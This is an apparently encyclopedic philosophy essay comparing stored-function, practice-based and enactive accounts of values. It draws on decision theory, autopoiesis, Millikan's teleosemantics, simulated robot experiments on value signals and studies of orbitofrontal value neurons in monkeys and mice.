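# Enactive and Practice-Based Accounts of Values

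## What it means to have a value, and two pictures of it

Philosophers have given two broad kinds of account of what it is to have values. On the first, a person's values are something inside her that exists before she has to choose and ranks the things she could do or bring about. On the second, her values consist in what she keeps doing, including how she deals with other people and how she corrects herself. This doesn't require an inner ranking. Enactive and practice-based accounts are of the second kind. Enactivists, who hold that minds arise from an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, trace values back to the work an organism does to stay alive. Practice-based accounts start from practices, which are shared activities such as medicine or chess whose participants judge one another's performance by common standards.

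### Valuing something and its being valuable

"Honesty is valuable" means that honesty has worth. "The doctor values honesty" describes the doctor, and it could be true even if honesty were worthless. The dispute is about the second kind of statement. A held value is something that an agent cares about and that guides the agent's actions.

Valuing something and believing it valuable can each occur without the other. In *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Kubala (2017) borrows an example from Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in which a reader judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but has no emotional or practical investment in them. Kubala also invents Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of everybody's time. While living in Munich during a European football championship, Rafael starts watching the matches in pubs, learns about the German players, is frustrated when Spain score in the final,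 and feels no shame about any of it. When asked, he still says football is not a worthy pursuit. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing it valuable.

Kubala rejects the obvious reply that Rafael must believe it deep down. He argues that the only grounds for attributing that hidden belief to Rafael are his new feelings and habits, so these explain why we attribute the belief, and not the other way round. The point matters well beyond football, since much of the larger dispute is about whether conduct like this must have anything inner behind it.

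Kubala adapts Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing, which has four parts: a belief that the thing is good, a susceptibility to various emotions about it, a disposition to feel that those emotions are merited, and a disposition to treat considerations about it as reasons when deciding what to do. Kubala drops the belief and keeps the other three. Valuing something still involves much more than a tendency to behave in a certain way. A doctor who values honesty with her patients tells them the truth, but she also feels uneasy after giving an evasive answer, thinks the unease is deserved, and counts "he would go home misled" as a reason against the soothing phrase she was about to use.

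### The doctor on each picture

On the stored-function view, the doctor's honesty is an inner item that meets three conditions: it exists before the occasion of choice, its content ranks options or outcomes, and it causes the choice. A principle she makes up afterwards to justify what she said fails the first condition. A fond memory of an honest teacher may exist beforehand and influence her, but it fails the second because it doesn't rank anything. A code of conduct that she learned by heart but never acts on fails the third.

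So when she walks into the consulting room with a bad scan result, she already carries an item that ranks candour above evasion. She works out what effect each possible sentence would have, uses the item to rank those outcomes, and speaks accordingly. If she is exhausted one evening and lies, the item may be unchanged, with tiredness having kept her from acting on it.

A practice-based account of the same doctor describes what she does. She books a longer appointment when the news is bad. She calls a patient back the next morning because the answer she gave him was too soft. She corrects a junior colleague for fudging a prognosis, and accepts correction when a nurse catches her doing the same. After a patient tells her that survival statistics on the first day didn't help him, she changes how she begins these conversations. On this view, her valuing honesty consists in doing these things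 and continuing to correct how she does them. A practice-based theorist doesn't look for a separate value that causes them.

*Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) offers the closest published match to this contrast, distinguishing a "layer-account" of valuing from a "surface-account". On the layer-account, to value something is to have a mental state that represents it as valuable. The person's dispositions to act, feel and deliberate in characteristic ways are typically effects of that state, and so evidence for it. On the surface-account, to value something is to have those dispositions to a sufficient degree. These accounts don't exactly match the two pictures. The stored-function view is related to the layer-account but more specific, because the mental state in the layer-account need not rank anything. The surface-account concerns one person's dispositions, while practice-based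 writers also include other people and the history of a person's revisions.

Jahn and Beck's test case is Barak, who for years attends to his partner Abby's needs, shares her ups and downs and works through their quarrels. He then becomes severely depressed and loses nearly all of these dispositions, but still sincerely says that he values the partnership. A surface-theorist concludes that he no longer values it. A layer-theorist can treat what he says as good evidence that the representation survives, and conclude that he still values the partnership. Jahn and Beck leave the question open. They suspect that much depends on whether people want the concept to explain behaviour by a person's cognitive make-up or to tell them how that person will act when it matters, and they allow that both accounts might be right in different contexts.

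Jahn and Beck cite behavioural welfare economics as evidence that people hold something like the stored-function view. Economists in this field try to measure wellbeing from people's preferences, but they accept that circumstances distort choices, so they "purify" the preferences first. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that purification only makes sense if an inner rational agent produces orderly preferences, which a psychological shell then distorts before they lead to action. This is roughly a stored ranking that causes behaviour, and the critics think it is very bad psychology. Johanna Thoma, who defends the approach, does without the inner agent and builds preferences out of more basic desires. Jahn and Beck reply that these desires are still inner representations which a further process takes as inputs.

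### Utility functions and what the theorem proves

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, seems to support the stored-function view because it describes agents with utility functions, which assign each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Suppose the doctor would rather give her patient a vague answer than a comforting falsehood, and would most like the patient to know the truth. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 record that order, and so do 1, 2 and 300.

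To record how much she prefers one outcome to another takes more information, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, writing in 1944, got it from gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the method with three holiday destinations; it works equally well for the doctor. She can give the vague answer herself or hand the conversation to a colleague, who will tell the patient the truth with some probability and otherwise lie. Find the probability at which she doesn't mind which happens. Say it is 3/4. Put the lie at 0 and the truth at 1, and the vague answer goes at 3/4, because

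1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The left-hand side is the gamble's expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Scores of 1, 4 and 5 would work equally well, since 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5.

The relative gaps between the numbers can affect which choice is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If getting wet scores 0, staying dry with an umbrella to carry 5, and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. Changing the scores to 2, 4 and 8 keeps their order but gives leaving the umbrella the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

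Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a function exists for an agent exactly when her preferences over gambles meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: she can compare any two options.
2. Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
3. Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
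4. Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third thing.

She meets all four conditions if and only if outcomes can be assigned numbers such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. These numbers are fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Many people don't meet the four conditions, as an example devised by the economist Maurice Allais in the 1950s shows. In a draw with 100 tickets, they prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,400 on 66 tickets, $2,500 on 33 and nothing on one. If those 66 tickets pay nothing in both options, many prefer 33 chances of $2,500 to 34 chances of $2,400. No utilities fit both choices, because the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. People who choose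 this way still care about money, so caring about something can't be the same as meeting the four conditions.

Meeting these conditions also doesn't show that a utility function is stored anywhere. The theorem constructs the numbers from the doctor's preferences, and the construction works whether those preferences came from an inner table of scores, from habit, or from asking herself each time what her old teacher would have done. Buchak's *Decision Theory* cites Zynda's example of an agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability, and who follows some rule other than maximising expected utility, but who has exactly the same preferences as someone who does maximise it. The theorem shows only that an agent with consistent preferences chooses as if she maximised expected utility.

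Decision theorists disagree about what utilities are. Buchak asks separately whether preferences define a person's utilities or only reveal them, and whether utilities correspond to anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire. Functionalists combine the answers, holding that utility is real and is partly defined by its role in preference. According to Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016), philosophers typically regard utilities as real features of the mind and economists regard them as mere representations of preference. But even the philosophers' reading doesn't imply the stored-function view, since a desire can be real and have a strength without being a separate item that exists before the choice and causes it. The theorem leaves open whether utilities are stored, so settling that requires other evidence. The freedom to choose a zero and a unit for utility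 doesn't count against storage, just as the different zeros and units of Celsius and Fahrenheit don't count against temperature being real.

### Three claims that people run together

What values consist in, what mechanism produces valuing, and how anyone finds out what an agent values are three separate questions. Writers on this subject often argue for an answer to one and then assume an answer to another without supporting it.

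Suppose neuroscientists found a structure in the doctor's brain that ranks her options and drives her speech. A practice-based theorist could accept this finding. The theorist would say that the structure enables the doctor to keep acting honestly, but that her honesty is the conduct itself. Jahn and Beck allow that the surface-account can accept such a finding too, since it treats the mechanism behind a person's dispositions as inessential to what she values.

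Now suppose that no such structure turned up, and that the doctor's candour depended on habit, hospital routine and her colleagues' expectations. Someone could accept this too and still deny that her values consist in any of these things. Gary Watson once identified a person's values with the principles she would articulate, in a calm moment and without self-deception, as defining a good life. A follower of Watson could say that routine produces the doctor's candour but that her values are those principles. The origin of her honesty doesn't settle what her values consist in either, since years on the wards may have made her honest by leaving a stored ranking behind.

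Both sides can agree that the best way to learn what the doctor values is to watch her for a few years. One side takes her conduct as evidence of the value, as a rash is evidence of measles, while the other holds that the value consists in her conduct. So the fact that people learn each other's values by watching doesn't show that values are conduct. A practice-based theorist also doesn't have to rely on watching, since asking the doctor is often quicker and she may well know what she values.

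### Four questions for any account

On the stored-function view, a value guides action because the stored item causes the choice. If valuing honesty instead consists in honest activity, it is harder to see how the value could explain any particular honest act. Either view also risks being empty. Martin and Lembo (2020), in *On the Other Side of Values*, complain that some sociologists in effect define a value as anything that leads people to do what they tend to do. By that standard, they argue, a leech moving towards skin has values, and so does a rock rolling downhill. Their complaint is aimed at colleagues who place values deep inside the person, but it would apply equally to a practice-based theorist who equated values with regular behaviour.

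The same definition would make it impossible for an agent to fail by its own values, which people seem to do. Martin and Lembo recall the Southern landowners whom Gunnar Myrdal interviewed for his work on race in America, men who earnestly told him how much honesty mattered to them and also bragged of cheating Black people. They may have valued honesty and betrayed it, or they may have valued only honesty among whites and lived up to that. A defender of stored values can call the cheating a failure if the men had honesty stored as a value and something overrode it. A practice-based theorist has to find a standard within the activity itself that the activity can fail to meet.

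Any account of values also needs some way to distinguish between kinds of change, because "her values are different now" is true of all of them. Ten years on, the doctor may have come to think that being honest with a patient never required pressing a prognosis on him if he didn't want to hear it. She seems to hold the same value but understand it better. If a cynical employer had instead worn her down until she stopped minding small lies, the change would look like a loss. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, discusses people who acquire values in a way that damages their ability to assess those values or how they acquired them. Several philosophers say that such values are not the person's own.

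The last question is what settles which values an agent has. On the surface-account, there may be no clear answer for Barak in the early stages of his decline, when he has lost some of his dispositions and kept others. Jahn and Beck expect surface-theorists to disagree about where the threshold lies. Unfamiliar situations raise a worse difficulty, related to the rule-following problem that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. If no patient has yet asked the doctor to keep a diagnosis from him, everything she has done so far fits both "tell patients the truth" and "tell patients the truth unless they ask you not to". Her past actions therefore don't settle which of the two applies when a patient first asks.

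## The enactive definition of value

Enactivists trace value back to organisms far simpler than humans. Some things are good for a bacterium and others bad, and it often moves accordingly, even though it has no principles and no others to correct it. Enactivists explain this by what the bacterium has to do to stay alive, without supposing that it contains a ranking of outcomes. They build their account of human values on this explanation.

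Their approach got its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that an organism "enacts" its world. They meant that the significance its surroundings have for it depends on how it acts in them. They opposed the idea that a mind first forms an inner picture of the world and then works out what to do about it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enactivists understand even the most abstract thinking as an activity of the organism.

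Value played a small part in the book. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Nathaniel Barrett finds that its norms are only prohibitions, so a living system must avoid states in which it can't continue, but no permitted state is better than another. The larger claims about value came a decade later, when Varela took up the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas.

### Organisms that make themselves

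Immanuel Kant observed that the parts of an organism exist by means of and for the sake of one another, so that an organism is "both cause and effect of itself". He concluded that people can't understand organisms without ascribing purposes to them, but he left open whether organisms really have any. Many modern biologists think organisms only appear to have purposes, and they explain this appearance by natural selection. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, argue that the purposes are real.

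Much of the case for the enactive definition of value comes from Jonas's account of metabolism. A boulder lasts by keeping its matter, but an organism must keep replacing its matter to stay alive. Jonas concluded that an organism's existence is its own achievement, and that even the simplest organism has something at stake in what happens to it. A clock, by contrast, has a purpose only because somebody uses it to tell the time.

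Jonas had no scientific theory of how matter could organise itself in this way. Weber and Varela supply one from biology, and later enactivists have revised it. The theory is easiest to understand through the example of a single cell.

A cell's metabolism produces the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of the metabolism from drifting apart. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007, published as a book chapter in 2010) call a network like this "operationally closed", meaning that each process in it is made possible partly by other processes in the network. An operationally closed cell still takes in food and gets rid of waste.

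Enactivists call a system autonomous when it produces and maintains its own identity through such mutually dependent processes. This sense of autonomy is unrelated to a patient's right to refuse treatment or a country's right to govern itself. A car engine isn't autonomous in this sense. Its parts depend on one another while it runs, since the alternator charges the battery that powers the ignition, but running the engine doesn't make new pistons.

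A cell makes its own parts. Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana, working in Santiago in the early 1970s, named this self-production "autopoiesis". Weber and Varela define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components, which must continually regenerate that network and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings. Autonomy is the broader idea. Varela also applied it to the immune and nervous systems, each of which he thought maintained its own identity. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace autonomy back to autopoiesis but warn against treating the two theories as one, because the later work extends the original and perhaps departs from it.

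The cell's self-production is also precarious, which means that it would end if the activity sustaining it ended. This precariousness is why things can be good or bad for the cell. If nothing could stop a process, what happened around it would make no difference to it. Jonas suggested that mortality might be "the narrow door through which value" entered an otherwise indifferent universe.

Weber and Varela think that self-production gives the cell a purpose and a point of view, and they call it "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". The cell's surroundings then acquire meaning according to how they affect its survival. A bacterium feeding on sucrose relies on chemical properties that sucrose would have even if nothing were alive, but sucrose is food only because some organisms can metabolize it.

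### Why self-production isn't enough

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, thought that this moved too quickly from self-production to caring about anything. A cell might go on producing its parts at the same rate whatever happens. A small tear in its membrane would close because new membrane is always arriving, but a large one would kill it. Such a cell is robust, because it survives a range of disturbances, but it does nothing differently when it is close to death. Its self-production either continues or stops. A change that brings it nearer to stopping isn't yet worse from the cell's own point of view, because nothing in the cell responds to the change as a danger.

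Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system monitors its own state, detects at least some of the tendencies that are taking it towards the limit of its viability, and counteracts them before it reaches that limit. Viability is the range of conditions in which the system can continue. The system doesn't need a concept of death to do this. Only an adaptive system engages in what enactivists call sense-making, which is evaluating encounters by what they mean for its own continuation. Thompson (2011) likewise regards autopoiesis as necessary but not sufficient for being a living thing.

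Some organisms adapt without moving. Di Paolo and colleagues give the example of a sulphur bacterium that survives without oxygen in marine sediment by changing its internal organisation. A bacterium that swims towards sugar also acts on its relation to its surroundings, which they count as the most basic form of agency.

### Value as an effect on viability

The chapter defines value as "the extent to which a situation affects the viability" of a process that sustains itself, is precarious and generates an identity. Its main example is autopoiesis, and it calls the value that comes with this process metabolic value.

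So value belongs to the situation of meeting sugar rather than to sugar itself, and only for a particular organism in a particular condition. Value also comes in degrees, because a meal does more for a starving cell than for a well-fed one. The definition doesn't refer to desires, beliefs or a ranking. It doesn't refer to organisms either, so other self-sustaining processes might generate values too. Di Paolo and colleagues admit that they don't know how far this goes, and they ask for whom such a process would generate value if it had no connection with anything living. A candle flame is an awkward case because its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it goes out if that stops. One could deny that a flame has an identity in the required sense, but this isn't obvious from the definition.

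The definition also describes something closer to what is good or bad for an organism than to what it cares about, so as it stands it doesn't define held value. A dose of radiation that a cell can't detect may greatly reduce its viability, and the dose then has negative value for the cell even though the cell doesn't respond to it. Di Paolo and colleagues accept this kind of gap between value and response. They hold that self-production is enough for metabolic value, but that an organism has to be adaptive before it appraises anything. Held value begins with sense-making at the earliest.

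Their saccharin example separates the two further. A bacterium swims up a gradient of saccharin as it would one of sugar, although saccharin doesn't feed it. Di Paolo and colleagues say that the bacterium has given significance to a sign that has no immediate connection with its metabolism, but that it can still generate meaning only from metabolic consequences. Presumably saccharin attracts it only because moving towards sweet things normally brings sugar. They conclude that organisms gain more freedom in what they can treat as significant as more steps come between a need and its satisfaction. An animal can want or fear something far away, and a human being can form an image of herself and be happy or frustrated with it.

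### The argument against built-in values

The obvious alternative is that evolution gave the bacterium its values. Its ancestors did well when they approached sugar, so perhaps its genes now contain a rule to the effect that sugar is good. Di Paolo and colleagues argue against this with an imaginary mutant. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If evolution has built a value into an organism, the value is there before the organism does anything, and an inner mechanism puts it into effect.
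2. If this mechanism is solely responsible for the organism's values, the rest of the organism makes no difference to what those values are.
3. In that case a mutation in the mechanism alone could replace "food is good" with "poison is good", and poison would then have positive value for the mutant even while killing it.
4. But poison can't have positive value for an organism that it kills. A mutation could make the substance good only by changing the organism so that it thrived on it, and then the substance would be food.
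5. So no inner mechanism is solely responsible for the organism's values. They depend on how the whole organism works.

They accept that water and food are good for practically every animal. They think this is true because of what animals are and what keeps them alive, and that looking for a part of the animal that makes it true is "like saying the speed of a car is in the gas pedal".

Their other case is a patient who takes increasing doses of an initially harmful drug during a long illness. He eventually survives doses that would kill most people, and his metabolism comes to depend on the drug until he would die without it. A built-in rule predicts the effects of things from what happened to the organism's ancestors, and his ancestors may never have encountered the drug. Di Paolo and colleagues conclude that his body as a whole determines the drug's new value. They call the general pattern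 semantic drift, in which an inner signal comes to stand for something else because the conditions it depended on have changed. They also demonstrate it with simulated robots.

They add evidence from sensory substitution. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported that blind people could learn to perceive visually using a device that turned camera images into patterns of touch on the skin. No one can have evolved to read touch on the skin as a picture, which is a good reason to think that people learn what such signals mean. But this is little evidence about values, because someone could learn to see through her skin without any change in what she wants.

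A bigger problem with the mutant argument is that "poison is good" can mean two things. If it means that poison benefits the mutant, step 4 is right. But it could also mean that the mutant values poison, in the sense that poison attracts it and guides what it does. This is possible, though the mutant would swim towards the poison and die. A defender of stored values can therefore accept the argument about benefit and still hold that an inner item determines what a creature pursues. The drug case has the same problem, because the patient may resent the drug his body needs, or not know he is taking it.

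An enactivist could reply that the mutant doesn't value the poison, because sense-making is part of how an organism keeps itself going, and swimming to its death isn't. But the bacterium in the saccharine gradient isn't feeding itself either, and Di Paolo and colleagues say that saccharine has significance for it. The natural distinction is that attraction to sweetness usually leads to sugar, whereas the mutant's attraction to poison has never benefited any organism. The reply then depends on what a response has done in the past, which is the starting point of the enactivists' main rival theory.

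### Purposes from a history of selection

Ruth Millikan gave the rival account in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), where she explained biological purposes by the history of selection. A heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Hearts also make a noise, but the noise doesn't help explain why they still exist, so it isn't what they are for. A diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, which is why a doctor can say that it is failing.

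Di Paolo and colleagues cite Millikan as an example of explaining purposes by evolution, and say that this idea turns into built-in values when people use it to model minds. But her account doesn't need the premise that leads to the absurd result about the mutant. Step 3 assumes that if a value comes from evolution, it must be whatever the organism's present mechanism treats as good. Millikan would deny this, because in her theory past selection determines what a mechanism is for, and a new mutation can't change which of its effects were selected. The mutant has inherited a mechanism for finding food, and that mechanism is malfunctioning because it now leads the mutant to poison. Millikan can agree that poison isn't good for the mutant without appealing to how the whole organism works at present.

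The drug case is harder for her because the patient's dependence is new, though she does have a way of handling novelty. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had, and the pattern still has the purpose of matching the background, because evolution selected a mechanism for producing matches. Perhaps the patient's body has adjusted to the drug through mechanisms selected for keeping its internal conditions steady. Each adjustment would then have a purpose, though no ancestor ever took the drug. It would be harder to conclude from this that the drug is now good for him, since that seems to depend on the current state of his body, as the enactivists say.

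Suppose that lightning struck a pond and, by chance, produced an exact copy of a living bacterium. The copy swims towards sugar, repairs itself and avoids poison. An enactivist would say that it has values from the first moment, because it is precarious and adaptive, while Millikan would say that none of its parts has a purpose yet, because nothing selected them. She accepted the same consequence for human beings, so an exact double of her, formed by chance, would at first have no beliefs or intentions. Many people find this hard to believe, and it is probably the enactivists' best case against her.

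Her best case against them is reproduction. A Pacific salmon exhausts itself swimming upriver, spawns and dies. Selection easily explains why this is what the salmon's body is for, but on the metabolic account of value, almost all of it is bad. To explain it, an enactivist has to find some other self-sustaining process that the salmon's journey serves, which raises the problem of conflicts between survival and other values.

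### Whether staying alive is valuing oneself

Barrett accepts much of the enactive picture and thinks that a theory of mind should have value at its centre, but he objects to the step from precariousness to self-affirmation. A process that would stop without constant activity is fragile, but this doesn't obviously show that the process has a positive value for itself. A candle flame is fragile in the same way, and few people think that it affirms its own existence.

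Barrett also argues that the norms which enactivists define precisely are all negative. They rule out whatever would take a system out of its range of viability and set no standard for anything inside that range. If so, a living system can't aim at becoming better. According to Barrett, Di Paolo's adaptive system aims only to restore itself when something has disturbed it. The restored system may work better than the old one, but only by luck. Barrett doubts that norms like these could account for creativity or enjoyment.

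Di Paolo's work has a good answer to part of this. The flame doesn't monitor or protect its wax supply, so it isn't adaptive, and the account requires adaptivity as well as precariousness. An adaptive system also responds to differences within its viable range, because it has to act before it reaches the limit. A bacterium with reserves for an hour and one with reserves for a minute may both be alive, but a situation that cut the first one's reserves to a minute would be bad for it, since the 2010 definition measures how much a situation affects viability. So Barrett is wrong if he means that this definition makes all viable states equal.

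But these are all still differences in how far the system is from failing. The best enactive reply to this part of the objection draws on a remark by Jonas, quoted by Weber and Varela. If lasting a long time were all that mattered, life would have been a mistake from the start, because stones last longer. What matters, Jonas wrote, is "duration of what?" Some processes can continue only by developing. A conversation in which both people keep repeating themselves is effectively over, so keeping it going means finding something new to say. If human beings take part in such self-sustaining processes, then the norm of continuing them already requires novelty and growth, and Barrett's contrast between persisting and improving largely disappears. Di Paolo and colleagues leave room for this by allowing values that don't reduce to metabolic ones. Barrett knows of the proposal that one organism may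 contain several such selves, but he thinks each would still value only its own persistence.

An enactivist who gives this reply must be able to say which process is going on, and what would count as its end, before deciding what is good for it. Biologists can do this for a cell, at least roughly. It is much harder to do for a conversation, because almost anything people say next could count as continuing it.

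None of this shows that a bacterium cares whether it lives. By Kubala's standard, which requires a susceptibility to emotions, it values nothing. Jonas thought otherwise, arguing that we know from inside what it is to want to go on living and recognise the same striving in other creatures: "Life can only be known by life". Di Paolo and colleagues concede that argument won't persuade a reader who can't see this for himself. That is a serious weakness if enactivists claim that bacteria have an inner life. It is less serious if they claim only that a bacterium regulates itself by standards that come from its own way of staying alive, which is all their definitions support.

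## Evidence on whether values are stored inside the agent

When enactivists argued against built-in values, they had in mind a theory of the brain by the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. He proposed that animals learn through a kind of natural selection among the connections in their brains. When an infant reaches for a toy, many connections take part in the movement, and they become stronger if it goes well. Something in the brain therefore has to register that it went well. Edelman proposed that a value system does this. It is a dedicated group of cells that signals how well behaviour is going and so directs learning. A value system for reaching, for example, becomes active when the hand comes close to its target.

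In Edelman's theory, evolution specifies these value systems before the animal is born, and the cells that produce behaviour do not evaluate it themselves. This allows behaviour to be very flexible. For example, infants' arms differ in length and weight, so genes could hardly specify the right muscle commands, but they could specify a signal for success and leave each infant to find the movements that produce it. There is also some evidence for the theory. Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, criticise it but accept that certain cells in the brain stem and limbic system become active at important events and affect how connections in the cortex change.

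A value system closely resembles the inner item in the stored-function view. It exists before the agent chooses, and it grades outcomes. It causes particular choices only indirectly, through learning.

### A robot that learned to avoid the light

Rohde and Di Paolo simulated a round, two-wheeled robot with two light sensors, one angled to the left and one to the right. The sensors register only whether there is light, not how bright it is. A small artificial neural network connects them to the wheels, and one extra neuron produces a number that has no effect on the robot's movements. An evolutionary procedure designed the network by generating many variants, scoring them and breeding from the best. A variant scored well if the robot approached a series of lights and the extra neuron's output rose as the robot got closer.

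The robot they analysed in detail had a very simple network, yet its extra neuron tracked the distance to the light remarkably well. The robot moved, and the neuron responded, as follows:

| Sensors detecting light | Movement | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Forward, drifting right | About 0 |
| Right only | Sharper turn to the right | About 0 |
| Both | Almost straight | About 0.5 |
| Left only | Turn to the left | About 0.8 |

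When only the left sensor detects light, the robot has usually arrived at the light. This signal depends on how the robot moves. It turns right until its left sensor detects the light, then approaches in nearly straight stretches, during which the light keeps passing in and out of the right sensor's range. On arrival, it circles the light anticlockwise, which keeps the light on its left.

In a second experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo kept the signal's wiring fixed and let evolution change only the three connections between the sensors and the wheels. The score was now the signal itself, so evolution favoured movements that kept it high, which is roughly how a value system should direct learning. The robot soon got worse at finding lights, and after 50 generations it was avoiding them in a large circle. A robot that keeps a distant light on its left gets as high a signal as one right beside the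 light.

This is semantic drift. At first, a high signal meant the robot was near the light, but only because of how the robot moved. Using the signal to change those movements weakened that connection, and the changes that followed weakened it further.

Rohde and Di Paolo also evolved robots in which the extra neuron could affect the rest of the network. Some of these robots needed the neuron to seek light, but it was part of the steering. It only passed on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, which helped the robot turn left at the right moments. A scientist studying the neuron would have found that its activity rose with success and that the robot couldn't find lights without it, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the neuron evaluated the robot's progress.

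The experiments are weaker evidence about animals. The original signal evolved to match the distance to the light, not to guide learning. Had it been selected for guiding learning, signals that lost their meaning as soon as behaviour changed would have done badly. A better sensor might also have prevented the drift, since a brightness reading goes up near a lamp however the robot got there. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that a value system can work in a sufficiently rigid setting, and they cite robots with a limited range of behaviour whose signals kept their meaning. But they argue that a living body constantly replaces its material, so Edelman's followers must explain what keeps the signal's meaning fixed. That demand is fair but not impossible to meet. Sweetness, for example, has accompanied sugar reliably enough to be a useful guide for many animals, even though saccharin is sweet without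 being sugar.

A defender of stored values could even deny that anything drifted. On this view, the signal may always have stood for light on the left and none on the right, and the robot became better at getting it. Only the experimenters had described it as a signal of closeness to the light. The stored content then stays constant, but the robot's normal behaviour was a very misleading guide to what it valued.

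### A robot that recovered from having its sensors swapped

Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field*, simulated a light-seeking robot that had no dedicated signal for success. Each of its neurons had a normal range of activity. When a neuron's activity left that range, its connections changed until the activity returned. The design follows the homeostat, a device the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built to show how a machine could restore its own stability. Simulated evolution selected robots that both sought lights and kept their neurons within range.

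Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010), which builds on his model, describes this as a minimal version of a 1962 experiment in which a person adapted to altered vision. At first the robot drove away from the lights, as expected. In time it began to approach them again, although evolution had selected these robots only for normal light seeking and internal stability (Di Paolo, 2006). The swap had pushed neurons out of range, so their connections kept changing until the activity settled, and in this robot settled activity coincided with approaching lights.

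Di Paolo and colleagues say that light has positive value for this robot, and that this value emerges from the robot's ongoing interaction with its surroundings and isn't located in any one part. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, which presents another simulated agent, Iizuka and Di Paolo make the same claim about preferences. They think that a preference both constrains behaviour and is shaped by it.

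The robot shows that an agent can seek light, and resume seeking it after a serious disruption, without an internal ranking of light above darkness. But the robot does have stored standards, though they aren't about light. Each neuron has a normal range before the robot is exposed to any light, and that range divides the neuron's states into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

The robot is weaker evidence for the enactive definition of value, because that definition requires a precarious process. Neither the robot nor a simulated neuron dies when the neuron goes out of range. Di Paolo also linked stable neurons to light seeking himself, by rewarding both in the robot's score. Had he rewarded stability and light avoidance instead, evolution might have produced a robot that recovered its avoidance after the swap. Rohde and Di Paolo likewise chose the score that led their robot away from the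 light. Di Paolo and colleagues describe the homeostatic robot only as a first step towards a model of sense-making, which seems about right.

### Neurons that track what a monkey will choose

In studies of animal brains, experimenters don't design the agent, but they could still mistake a neuron involved in steering for one that stores a value. Most of these studies concern the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain just above the eyes. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts.

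A monkey's choices between two juices show how much it values one relative to the other. Suppose it chooses one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, chooses four drops of apple over one of grape, and chooses either one when offered three drops of apple or one of grape. One drop of grape is then worth about three of apple to the monkey. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found some neurons whose firing tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, others that tracked the value of the chosen juice, and others that indicated only which juice the monkey chose. The firing of the neurons that tracked chosen value depended on both the type and the amount of juice, in a way that matched the monkey's preferences.

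In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that neurons' coding of value stayed the same when they changed which drinks were offered. A neuron that tracks the value of grape juice does so whether the alternative is apple juice or water. If the coding changed with every comparison, it couldn't guarantee consistent choices.

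Other researchers have interfered with the area directly. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) inactivated a corresponding area, and the animals' exchange rates between juices changed erratically. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation in monkeys disrupted the comparison of values without altering the values of the offers. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* treats the recording and stimulation results together as a long-awaited validation of the idea of value. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) likewise takes the three groups of neurons and the causal link to choice as established, but says the division of labour between this area and its neighbours is still under investigation.

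Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain does not normally make choices by calculating values. By value they mean a single number for a thing's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good, so that an animal could compare food with water or rest. They allow that the brain may calculate such numbers when it has to.

Critics of the neural evidence for stored values mainly object that many other things rise and fall with value. An animal pays more attention to a reward it likes, responds to it more vigorously and learns more from it, so a neuron that tracks any of these will appear to track value. In some recordings, most neurons in the area have no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises. With only three or four rewards in an experiment, neurons that only signal which reward is present could easily produce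 this pattern by chance.

They also cite a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, in which neurons fired weakly for a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one, but the inference isn't secure. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* confirms that neurons adjust their firing to the range of values on offer and reports that changing the range doesn't change monkeys' preferences. The rest of the circuit apparently corrects for the adjustment, so the scale can be stable even if the firing of single neurons isn't.

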